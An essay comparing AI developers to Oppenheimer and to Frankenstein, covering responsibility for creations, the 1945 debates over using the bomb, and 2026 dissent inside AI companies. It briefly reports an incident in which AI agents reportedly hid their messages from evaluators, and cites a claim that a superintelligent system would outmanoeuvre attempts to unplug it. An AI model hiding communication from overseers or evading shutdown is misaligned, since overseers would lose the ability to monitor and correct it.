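Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023. Josh Weiss reported in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"* that Nolan, at a panel after a screening the weekend before, said leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'". Nolan said they were looking to Oppenheimer's story to learn what responsibilities scientists have to society when their inventions may have unintended consequences. This is a secondhand account from a director with a film to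 promote, and he named none of the researchers. It is still believable, given what those researchers were reading.

Nolan wanted accountability. He said the film had no easy answers but could show where some of the responsibilities lie. He worried most about AI in defence, especially that machines might one day control nuclear weapons. If we let people treat an AI system as separate from those who program and deploy it, he said, "then we're doomed". Norbert Wiener had made much the same complaint about the people keenest on automatic machines.

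This is an odd lesson to draw from Oppenheimer, because nobody tried to blame the bomb for Hiroshima. But Nolan's point holds even if AI never becomes as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, since a company can try to avoid responsibility by blaming ordinary software.

Some developers had wanted *Oppenheimer* to be a different kind of film. Altman posted that he had hoped it would "inspire a generation of kids to be physicists" but that it had "really missed the mark". He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had done this for start-up founders. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, had hoped for a true-story "Avengers of Science", though he still called it a good movie. Vice's *The People Building AI with 'Existential Risk' Are Really Not Getting 'Oppenheimer'* was scathing about both men, and pointed out that *The Social Network* is about the emptiness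 of ambitious tech executives.

Altman may have been right about the film's effect on its audience, however. A young viewer can watch a portrait of a lonely, ruthless founder and still want to start a company. If so, Nolan's own film may not work as the cautionary tale he hoped it would be.

Vice made the broader charge that the heads of AI companies gain when investors, politicians and military leaders think of AI as something like nuclear weapons. It cited Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which was developing an AI platform for military customers. Karp had written a newspaper essay with a chart that, in Vice's description, presented 50,000 kilotons of explosive as comparable to ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. That is a poor comparison because parameters, unlike kilotons, measure only size and not effect.

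Vice was less convincing when it called ChatGPT a "word calculator", a description that seems less accurate now than it did then. A claim can also be true even if the person making it has a motive. In May 2023 Altman had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he had called for an international body like the UN's nuclear watchdog to regulate AI. If he had only wanted to sell software, he could have chosen a less alarming comparison, such as electricity.

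### Which moment do people mean?

After the film, journalists applied the comparison to particular people. In September 2023, Weil compared Altman to Oppenheimer in *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a New York magazine profile. Altman insisted that his AI could destroy civilization even as he hastened its arrival. In October 2026, people were still arguing over whether he deserved the comparison. Pillay (2025) extended it to the heads of the leading companies in a TIME article, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. The article opens by noting that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI that year, and that the executives themselves predicted that within four years their systems would do most work that needs only a laptop.

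Altman kept making the comparison too. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in 2025, he likened the creation of advanced AI to the development of the atomic bomb, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*, and said that "no one can predict the future". The remark partly excuses him in advance, because it is hard to blame a maker for harm that nobody could have foreseen. But it doesn't reduce his forward-looking responsibility, since a person who releases something unpredictable has more reason to keep watching it.

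Nolan's remark was still circulating three years later, with a different emphasis. Nolan had been asking who is accountable, but Afifi-Sabet (2026), in the headline of *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*, presented the remark as putting into perspective "the scale of change AI will bring".

Writers also have different episodes of Oppenheimer's life in mind. Klare (2025), writing in The Nation, places the Oppenheimer moment in the summer of 1945. Germany had surrendered, which removed the original reason for the bomb, and many atomic scientists opposed using it on Japan. Oppenheimer and the other leaders at Los Alamos sped up the work anyway. Klare applied the phrase to an AI leader, whom he accused of unleashing a potentially cataclysmic technology "with no regard for consequences". Klare makes Oppenheimer sound more powerful than he was, because the government decided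 to drop the bomb, but Oppenheimer did continue the work when he could have resigned.

Noema's *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* also warns of another Oppenheimer moment, in which anti-China feeling in Washington could bring down an AI scientist who works with Chinese colleagues for the good of humanity, much as anti-communism helped to bring down Oppenheimer in 1954. The article expresses the hope that Altman will be spared this. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the venture capitalist Torenberg (2026) starts instead with the meeting at which President Truman brushed off Oppenheimer's guilt.

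If a speaker means Klare's moment, the developer still has a choice and deserves blame for choosing badly, but if the speaker means Noema's, the developer is trying to do the right thing and needs protection from the state.

Outsiders have issued more warnings as AI has improved. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* told readers to think of the present as "the dawn of a new Atomic Age". An opinion piece in Scientific American, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, argued that the United States should have listened when Oppenheimer warned of an arms race. In December 2026, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concluded from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and therefore a heavy responsibility.

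Those last two lessons are hard to reconcile. If the government ignored the most famous physicist in the country, scientists can't have had much influence, at least by then. The most likely explanation is that their influence was greatest before the bomb worked, when the government still needed them to build it.

Some critics think all such comparisons do harm. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. These analogies are used in Washington, where some have called for a government-run Manhattan Project for AI.

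Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc.*, bases his warning on a difference between Oppenheimer's work and commercial AI development. He asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, and start selling nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He objects that a few companies take the profits from AI and leave the public with the risks. Oppenheimer worked on a government project and had no shares in the bomb, so whatever else made it hard for him to stop, he had no investors expecting a return.

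## Was Frankenstein's fault making the creature or abandoning it?

In Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025), a war profiteer named Harlander, who does not appear in Shelley's novel, pays for Victor's experiments because he wants the key to immortality. In WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, a radio discussion broadcast on Halloween 2025, the film writer Scott Collura described Harlander as more or less a venture capitalist. The programme also played an interview in which del Toro said that natural stupidity worried him more than artificial intelligence, and that he wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", since Victor creates something without considering the consequences.

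The film's slogan, "Only monsters play God", implies that Victor's fault was making the creature. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) objects that the interesting part comes after the creature opens his eyes, when Victor has to work out what he owes the creature. Applied to AI, the slogan implies that developers should stop work, while the objection implies that they should look after what they make.

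In *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, published in TIME, Luzzi (2026) argued that the novel can help us understand and deal with AI. Some readers think that besides making and abandoning the creature, Victor was at fault for wronging someone who had claims of his own.

### Victor's warnings

Victor himself provides the main evidence for the view that he should not have made the creature. Before he begins his story, he tells Walton that he hopes knowledge will not be "a serpent to sting you", as it was for him. Later, when he refuses to tell Walton the secret of life, he says that a man who believes his native town is the world is much happier than one who wants to become greater than his nature allows.

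Taken literally, that would rule out most of science, and Walton's voyage too. But Victor also offers a narrower test, that a study is wrong if it weakens your affections and spoils your taste for simple pleasures. His own work failed on both counts. He stopped writing to his family, missed an entire summer, and tortured living animals to learn how to animate dead matter. He claims that if everyone had kept to this rule, Caesar would have spared his country, and America "would have been discovered more gradually", without the destruction of Mexico and Peru. Victor is complaining about haste and obsession here, since he doesn't say that America should have stayed undiscovered. A developer who took him seriously could still build things, but more slowly, and with staff who kept in touch with their families.

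Shelley also has Victor consider a less ambitious project. Once he knows how to give life, he wonders whether to attempt a being like himself or "one of simpler organization", and he chooses the man because his first success has made him overconfident. So even if he was wrong to make this creature, he might not have been wrong to make a simpler one. Had he started with something about as intelligent as a frog, he could have learned how his creations behave while he could still easily control them.

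The Culturist (2026), in *What Is Special About Human Beings?*, still reads the novel as a broader warning about hubristic technology, and says its deeper question is whether anyone can manufacture what makes human life valuable. On the WBUR programme, Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at Notre Dame who wrote *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, argued against reading the book as a tale against science. She said Shelley knew the science of her day well and went to watch scientists give demonstrations. That is good evidence that Shelley wasn't hostile to science in general, but weaker evidence about her view of Victor's experiment, since plenty of people who like chemistry would still have stopped him from making the creature.

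### The unfinished mate

Victor acts on his own warning once, when he tears apart the second creature before she is alive. His first experiment went badly, but he argues only that he cannot tell whether the next one will too. The second creature might be "ten thousand times more malignant than her mate", or presumably she might be gentler. He destroys her because he and his family would get peace from the bargain, while the danger would fall on future generations who had no say in it.

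Victor's argument doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is. This makes it powerful, perhaps too powerful, since any couple deciding whether to have a child could worry that a descendant will become a tyrant. Victor's case differs because his creatures are stronger than people, might breed, and couldn't be called back once they had spread. His argument is strongest against things with all of these features. Hunt compares it to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularize, in which artificial intelligence grows and multiplies until people have no control over it.

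For an AI developer, this would mean refusing to build the next system if there is no good way to predict its behaviour, even if customers have already been promised one. It is less restrictive than a general halt, because the developer could keep running its existing systems and could start building again if prediction improved. But the existing systems would remain as dangerous as before. Frankenstein, PBC, an anonymous parody of an AI company's website, lists Creature v1.0 as "At large" and the mate, "Creature v2.0", as "Discontinued".

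Victor may have been right to destroy the creature's unfinished mate, but he did it badly. He acts in a fit of passion while the creature watches, without asking anyone's advice or planning for what the creature will do next. He also doesn't seem to consider making a mate who couldn't have children, which would have removed the danger to the human race, though not the danger that she herself would be violent. Hunt calls the destruction a "tyrannical and murderous act of cruelty", however well Victor meant it. "Murderous" is arguable, because the body was never alive, but when Victor goes back to clear up, he almost feels that he has mangled a living human being.

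If the creature was telling the truth about going quietly to South America, Victor's refusal to make him a companion led to the deaths of Clerval, Elizabeth and Victor's father. If the creature was lying, or could not control what his children did, the refusal may have saved everyone else. Readers cannot tell which from the novel. An AI company that cancelled a dangerous system would be in a similar position, because it could show investors what the decision had cost but not the disaster it had prevented.

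### The creature's complaint

Victor also blames neglect for his own ruin. When he was thirteen, his father glanced at the book of alchemy Victor was reading and called it "sad trash". Victor says he might never have had the ideas that ruined him if his father had taken the trouble to explain why.

The creature makes the same kind of argument on the glacier, with much better evidence. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor. He says Victor in particular should help him because a maker owes justice and even affection to what he has made, while the other people who spurned him owe him nothing. Victor accepts some of this and decides that he ought to make the creature happy before complaining that the creature is wicked.

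The creature's conduct at the cottage supports him. At first he stole some of the family's food at night. When he realised they were going hungry, he stopped, although nobody had taught him to, and lived on berries, nuts and roots. Readers have only his word for it, and he tells the story just before asking for a favour. But the novel has no rival account of those months, and he confesses to much worse things in the same conversation.

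Most recent writers who compare AI developers with Victor blame him for abandoning the creature rather than for making it. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025), in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?*, give Shelley's lesson as "don't walk away from what you create". McKinney (2025), in *Thoughts on ‘Frankenstein,’ AI and the perils of our unfinished creation*, found the same lesson in del Toro's film. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, wrote, "We are Victor now." The Swiss commentator Zehnder (2026), in *#Verantwortungslücke 5*, agreed that the central point is how Victor escaped responsibility, rather than that he brought a body to life.

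Victor alone abandons the creature, but Budde, in *Frankenstein and AI*, thinks that with AI nobody takes full responsibility for the consequences. Companies are afraid of falling behind their competitors, and governments regulate only after the event. An AI system could therefore be abandoned without any one person having decided to abandon it. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, suspects that the monster is a convenient story because it distracts people from the doctor, by which he means the companies.

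Part of this reading's appeal may be that it lets the work continue. Greenbaum, a law professor, and Gerstein, who works in biomedical informatics, write that the fork in the road comes after creation, and that people are already building advanced AI in any case. That doesn't make them wrong, and they do say in unusual detail what staying would involve. Their example of harm is a legal brief in which, they report, 21 of 23 case citations were AI inventions. They want AI companies to follow rules like those for medicines:

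- Companies would document where their training data came from and check it for bias and contamination.
- They would test systems for uses such as law and medicine before release, and record how often the systems go wrong.
- They would keep watching after release. A system with few errors would get extra monitoring, one with more would need mandatory fixes, and one that kept failing would come off the market.

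The first two happen before release, so much of a maker's duty in their scheme comes before their fork. They also note that most drugs fail their trials, and think that is what trials are for. A company that accepted the scheme would have to be ready to give up on a system it had already paid for, which is closer to Victor destroying his unfinished second creature in Orkney than to a patient parent.

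Their best example of monitoring is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that doubled the risk of heart attacks. They credit monitoring with preventing tens of thousands of deaths, but doctors had prescribed the drug to more than 80 million people. Medicines are also easier to test in one important respect, because a drug cannot try to hide its side effects. Zehnder wrote after an incident in which, by his account, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to hide their messages from the people evaluating them.

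### Could Victor have guided him?

The French philosopher Bruno Latour made the fullest case for the abandonment reading in "Love Your Monsters", a 2011 essay written mainly for environmentalists. He argued that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, and that people make a similar mistake when they blame their technologies for harm caused by their own failure to care for them. He thought makers should expect unwanted consequences and stay involved, as parents do when their children turn out differently than they hoped. He took precaution to mean following through on what one has done rather than refusing to act.

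Latour doesn't promise makers complete control, which parents don't have either. But his advice assumes that attention does some good and that there is time for it to work. People worried about advanced AI doubt this. They fear that a developer could stay, watch carefully and still be unable to correct the system.

The novel makes the assumption look safer than it is. On his first night in the forest, the creature is cold and confused, and he sits down and cries. Almost any kind person could have taught him something. He also says he started out benevolent, so Victor mostly had to avoid ruining him. An AI developer cannot count on that start. Any decency a system has must come from its training, and Greenbaum and Gerstein point out that even the designers cannot reliably predict what their systems will produce.

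The creature doesn't stay helpless, either. On the glacier he reminds Victor that "thou hast made me more powerful than thyself", and in Orkney he calls himself Victor's master and orders him to obey. By then, even if Victor had come back with the best intentions, he would have had no means of making the creature do anything. Victor eventually pursues him across Russia and onto the Arctic ice, but he can only follow.

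Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who also took part in the WBUR discussion, wants developers to contain such a system from the start, with no access to the internet. He doubts that people could unplug a superintelligent one, because it would be twenty steps ahead of them and would have found another source of energy. He doesn't explain how it would do this, and he is making a prediction about a machine far more advanced than any he describes in detail. Still, he is right that supervision works only while the supervisor can still overrule the system.

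Good parenting doesn't guarantee that a child will turn out well. Shelley's Victor says that no creature could have had more tender parents than his, yet he made the creature and abandoned it. Del Toro thinks no generation in history has been raised right all across the globe. Staying can also be worse than leaving if the person who stays is cruel. Del Toro's Victor stays for a while, keeping the creature chained up and trying to teach him, but loses patience and sets fire to the building. Collura sees this Victor as passing on the abuse he suffered from his own father.

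A defender of the abandonment reading can reply that a maker who stays at least learns about what he has made. Victor learned nothing more about the creature until William was dead. If he had stayed and seen signs of danger in the first week, he could have acted while the creature was still weak.

A better reply is that the duty to look after something begins before it exists. Suppose a man who lives in a small flat buys a tiger cub. He may be devoted to it and manage well for several months, but he should have known that it would grow. His duty to care for it was a reason not to buy it. Similarly, someone who makes a thing he doesn't expect to be able to look after has decided in advance to abandon it. Before building a system, a developer who took this seriously would need good reason to think it could still correct the system once the system had become much more capable. Without such a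 reason, the developer should refuse to build it, as Victor refused to finish a second creature in Orkney.

Much of the disagreement between the two readings then becomes a factual question about how much control the developer will have. A maker can practise on weaker things first, such as the being "of simpler organization". But practice has limits, since even after years of experience with one creature, Victor could not predict what the second would be like.

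### What Victor owed the creature

If the creature had died of cold in the forest during his first week, William, Justine and the others would have lived, and only Victor would have known he had existed. If abandoning him was wrong only because it made him dangerous, then abandoning him would not have been wrong in that case.

Hunt would say Victor had still wronged the creature. She reads the novel as a study of the dangers of child abuse and connects it with Shelley's life. Shelley's first baby, born two months early, died in March 1815 at about two weeks old, and Shelley had dreams of warming her back to life. Hunt thinks we owe our children an environment in which they can develop humanely, whether we produce them biologically or through technology. She cites Latour on this point, as well as the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who proposed training an intelligent machine much as people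 bring up a child. In del Toro's film, as Hunt describes it, the creature tells Victor that he is someone, not something.

This reading spreads the blame beyond Victor. Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* places the novel in the context of Shelley's parents' struggle with social injustice, and notes that courts in the novel convict innocent people at two trials. At the end, the creature asks Walton why nobody hates Felix, who drove him from the cottage, or the man who shot him for saving a girl. If AI systems had claims of this kind, their users would also have obligations to them, and a developer couldn't meet all of those obligations alone.

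A developer who gave a system moral consideration would count the system's own interests, if it has any, when deciding how to train, use or delete it. Readers of the novel don't doubt that the creature suffers, but whether any AI system can suffer is an open question, and the writer Ted Chiang is among those who object to treating AI as conscious. A developer who was unsure might begin with cheap precautions, such as keeping a copy of a withdrawn system instead of erasing it.

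More demanding precautions to protect an AI system's possible interests could conflict with supervising it. Greenbaum and Gerstein would take a system off the market if it kept making mistakes. A drug such as Vioxx has no interest in staying on sale, but if an AI system did have interests, constant monitoring, forced retraining and withdrawal would all need a justification, much as locking up a person does. There might well be one. Someone who thinks Victor was right to destroy the mate will probably agree with him that his duty to humanity came first.

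Hunt hopes that the two duties call for the same actions, and that people might find a way forward if they could cherish what they make as they are meant to cherish their children. The creature offers Victor much the same hope: "Make me happy, and I shall again be virtuous." But he has just threatened to kill Victor's remaining friends if Victor refuses. Giving in to a threat differs from moral consideration, even if the person making it has a just complaint, though the two can look alike from the outside. Victor says he agreed to make the mate because justice demanded it, but admits he also considered the creature's power and threats.

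## How much control did Oppenheimer have over the bomb?

Victor could destroy his second creature, but if Oppenheimer had resigned from Los Alamos, the Army would have kept the plutonium, the laboratory and the aeroplanes. He did have a say in how the bomb was used, though. In June 1945 the government asked him for advice on this, and he recommended a direct attack on Japan. The popular version of his life understates his role by presenting him as a helpless man who builds a bomb that works as designed, sees politicians take it away and use it, and is sorry ever after.

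### The advice of June 1945

Oppenheimer gave his advice through the Interim Committee, a civilian group that made recommendations about the bomb to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. He served on the committee's Scientific Panel with three other physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. On 1 June 1945 the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on a target of military significance in Japan, as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

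Compton took the news to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, another part of the Manhattan Project, where it was badly received. By 11 June, seven scientists there, led by James Franck, had written a reply. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that scientists had previously been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries. The seven felt they no longer could, because this danger was much greater and they were among the few citizens who knew about it. They claimed no authority on policy, but thought this knowledge gave them a duty.

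Their argument was mostly about what would happen after the war. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at best, and an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four. They thought only an international agreement could prevent the race, and that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would have trouble persuading others to trust it to keep one. They therefore wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first, in a desert or on a barren island.

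Franck and his colleagues thought bombing Japan might be acceptable after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. If an international agreement looked unlikely, they suggested putting off even the demonstration so that the United States could build up its lead. Their report was cooler and more strategic than its reputation as a document of conscience suggests, but it still infuriated the project's authorities. A military censor inked over parts of the original, and where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, he changed "million" to "thousand".

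Compton forwarded the report with a critical note of his own, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever saw it.

The Scientific Panel answered the same question on 16 June, in two pages that Oppenheimer signed on behalf of all four members. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that the panel's scientific colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others stressed the American lives that immediate use might save. The panel leaned towards the second group. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

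That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the advice before it. The panel had just answered a political and military question, whether there was an acceptable alternative to bombing a city. If its members really felt unqualified, they could have limited their advice to what the bomb would do.

The remark about demonstrations was a technical judgement, but it rested on very little work. The historian Wellerstein (2012) observes in *Martian perspectives* that the Manhattan Project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into working out how it might end the war without bloodshed. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory best placed to study that question. He might have found that no demonstration would work, since the plutonium bomb was still untested and a dud in front of the Japanese would have been worse than no demonstration. General Groves might also have forbidden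 the study. But assigning a few physicists to the question for a fortnight was within a laboratory director's usual powers, and their work would have given Stimson more than an opinion to rely on.

The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The committee had reached the same conclusion three weeks earlier, so the panel's advice may have changed nothing. The panel had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. At Potsdam in July, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The government thus followed the part of the advice that suited its plans and mostly ignored the rest. Oppenheimer had influence while he agreed with his employers, but he did not find out in 1945 how much he would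 have had if he had disagreed.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb programme and sat on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the President directly. His first petition, of 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs at that stage of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago but, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard never submitted that version. He rewrote it to win more support.

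The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, several junior chemists and a woman whose job title was "Computer". Szilard had softened the demand, which also made it easier to satisfy. The Allies published terms at Potsdam on 26 July, without mentioning an atomic bomb, and Truman could have claimed that this met the main condition.

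Szilard had sent the earlier version of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a cover letter dated 4 July (Szilard, 1945). In the letter he pointed out that people were condemning ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that the scientists would have less excuse for theirs. *Groves Seeks Evidence* (Groves, 1945) shows that General Groves wrote to a contact in Britain on the same day for information about Szilard, whom he considered less than wholehearted about security.

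The petition reached Edward Teller at Los Alamos, but he didn't circulate it. Teller, a physicist, later became the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Decades afterwards, he told an interviewer quoted by the Nuclear Museum that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by saying that scientists had "no business to meddle" in political pressure of that kind. Teller said he was ashamed of giving in.

But in his letter at the time, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) gave his own reasons for doing nothing and didn't mention Oppenheimer. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He argued that the accident of having invented "this dreadful thing" gave scientists no right to a voice in how to use it. He thought their job was to get the facts to the public, and that using the bomb in combat "might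 even be the best thing" for that purpose.

Teller had reasons to improve the story later, because he had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954 and sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. But Wellerstein also found that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, with a handwritten note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. The note makes Teller's recollection more believable, and so does the panel's disclaimer of special competence, which is nearly the same argument. Oppenheimer probably did discourage the petition, but the evidence is one man's memory and a note, and nobody knows how many people at Los Alamos would have signed.

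In his memoirs, Teller decided that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and that Oppenheimer had been right about their political ignorance. He now thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman.

Compton also wanted to know what the Chicago scientists thought, and in July the chemist Farrington Daniels asked 150 of them to choose among five courses. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, sent him these figures:

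| Choice | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest, at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States before Japanese representatives, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
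| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base, and the voters may well have imagined different things. Supporters of the bombing could count its 69 votes as approval, and opponents as a request for a warning. Still, only 15 per cent chose the most effective military use, and about as few wanted no military use. Oppenheimer's panel was right that scientists disagreed, but its recommendation was much closer to the view of the 15 per cent than to the answers in between.

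Neither the petition nor the poll changed anything. According to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who was in charge of production, urged Groves to forward the papers to the President, but they never reached him. A letter from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, apparently did. Even General George Marshall, the country's top soldier, argued in vain for a warning first, according to the same report.

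Officials later listed the petition's signers, marked each one "Important" or "Not Important", and often noted when their employment had ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials wanted the lists for retaliation.

### Oppenheimer's loss of influence

Oppenheimer met Truman in October 1945 and, by the usual account, told him that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was annoyed and later called him a cry-baby. Truman told the story in more than one way, so the exact words are uncertain, but he answered, in essence, that the decision had been his own. The order to drop the bombs was Truman's decision, but Oppenheimer had signed the advice of 16 June.

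In 1949, Oppenheimer advised against building the hydrogen bomb. He chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which met on 29 October to consider an all-out effort to make one. Eight of the nine members attended and recommended against it. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that the country shouldn't make one. They were trying to control whether the weapon got built, which Oppenheimer had not tried to do with the atomic bomb in 1945.

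Truman overruled them in January 1950. *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay on Oppenheimer's hearing, reports that he offered to resign as chairman but that Gordon Dean, who headed the commission, refused his resignation. So he and the members who had agreed with him went on advising a programme they had opposed. He could have insisted on leaving and explained why in public, within the limits of secrecy. Instead he kept his access, and later dropped his objection to a new design he found "technically sweet".

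By the spring of 1954, Oppenheimer's advice had become evidence against him. At the security hearing, he testified that he hadn't known the view of Glenn Seaborg, the committee member who was absent in Sweden. The commission's counsel, Roger Robb, then produced a letter Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer two weeks before the meeting. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints the exchange. Seaborg had leaned reluctantly towards going ahead, so the letter made Oppenheimer look as if he had hidden a dissent. Oppenheimer said he didn't remember it, which may well have been true but was a poor answer when his candour was in question.

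The hearing also produced the best evidence of how Oppenheimer had understood his wartime job. He testified on 16 April that he "would have done anything" the government asked of him at Los Alamos, provided he thought it technically feasible (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). This is an odd defence, because it suggests that he would not have used more control if he had had it.

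General Groves, who had hired Oppenheimer despite his left-wing associations, testified the day before that he "would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today". Groves had known about many of these old associations during the war. He based his answer on the law, which had changed since then, but the government could also now manage without Oppenheimer.

Oppenheimer could have given up his advisory role without contesting the charges against him. In *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), his letter of 4 March answering those charges, he wrote that he did not want to keep an advisory post if nobody needed his advice, but he contested the case anyway. The commission ruled against him on 29 June, just before his clearance was due to expire, so taking it away made little practical difference except as a message to other advisers.

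### Dissent at AI companies in 2026

The nearest equivalent to Szilard's petition among AI developers is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Szilard's petition was secret, and the people with power over the bomb did not sign it, whereas several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* run the research, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

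The executives' signatures make the statement harder to ignore, but also a little strange, because Amodei could slow down Anthropic without the government's permission, whereas Szilard had to ask Truman because he didn't control the bomb. The signers cite competition as the reason, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented under the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

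Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September he resigned with a long post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

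There had been similar resignations before, but this time two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said, in posts that the Army would have treated as a crime in 1945. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

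The following weekend, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown. He wanted companies to take long enough to make their models safe, but not to stop training them. He committed Anthropic to immediately giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the rate of progress would have to wait until companies and governments agreed on them.

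Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that applies to everyone harms the leader least, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Oppenheimer's advice in 1949 to hold back helped to end his career in government. Amodei's advice has so far done him much less harm, so it is weaker evidence of his priorities, though it may still be sincere.

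The government's response was mild. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

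Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with the danger. This seems at odds with Marks's claim that the senior people worry most, though perhaps the executives are worried and carry on anyway.

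Her sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean almost any number. Nobody has published a poll of opinion inside these companies like the one Daniels took in Chicago. Hubinger and Marks have expressed similar fears under their own names, which makes her story plausible but doesn't show how common those fears are.

### Staying or leaving

In 1945, neither staying to object nor leaving had any visible effect on the bombing. Szilard and his fellow signers stayed and appealed through official channels, without success. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, had left Los Alamos some months earlier, but his departure didn't slow the work. Because the project was secret, scientists who stayed could appeal only to superiors, who could hold the appeal back, and those who left couldn't tell the public what they were leaving. This makes 1945 a poor guide to what an AI researcher should do, because Coxon could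 tell the public.

Coxon's departure drew attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, found that public interest in AI risk surged in the days after his post and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Hubinger and Marks, who had stayed at the company, probably helped too, because a company can dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than the head of its own alignment research.

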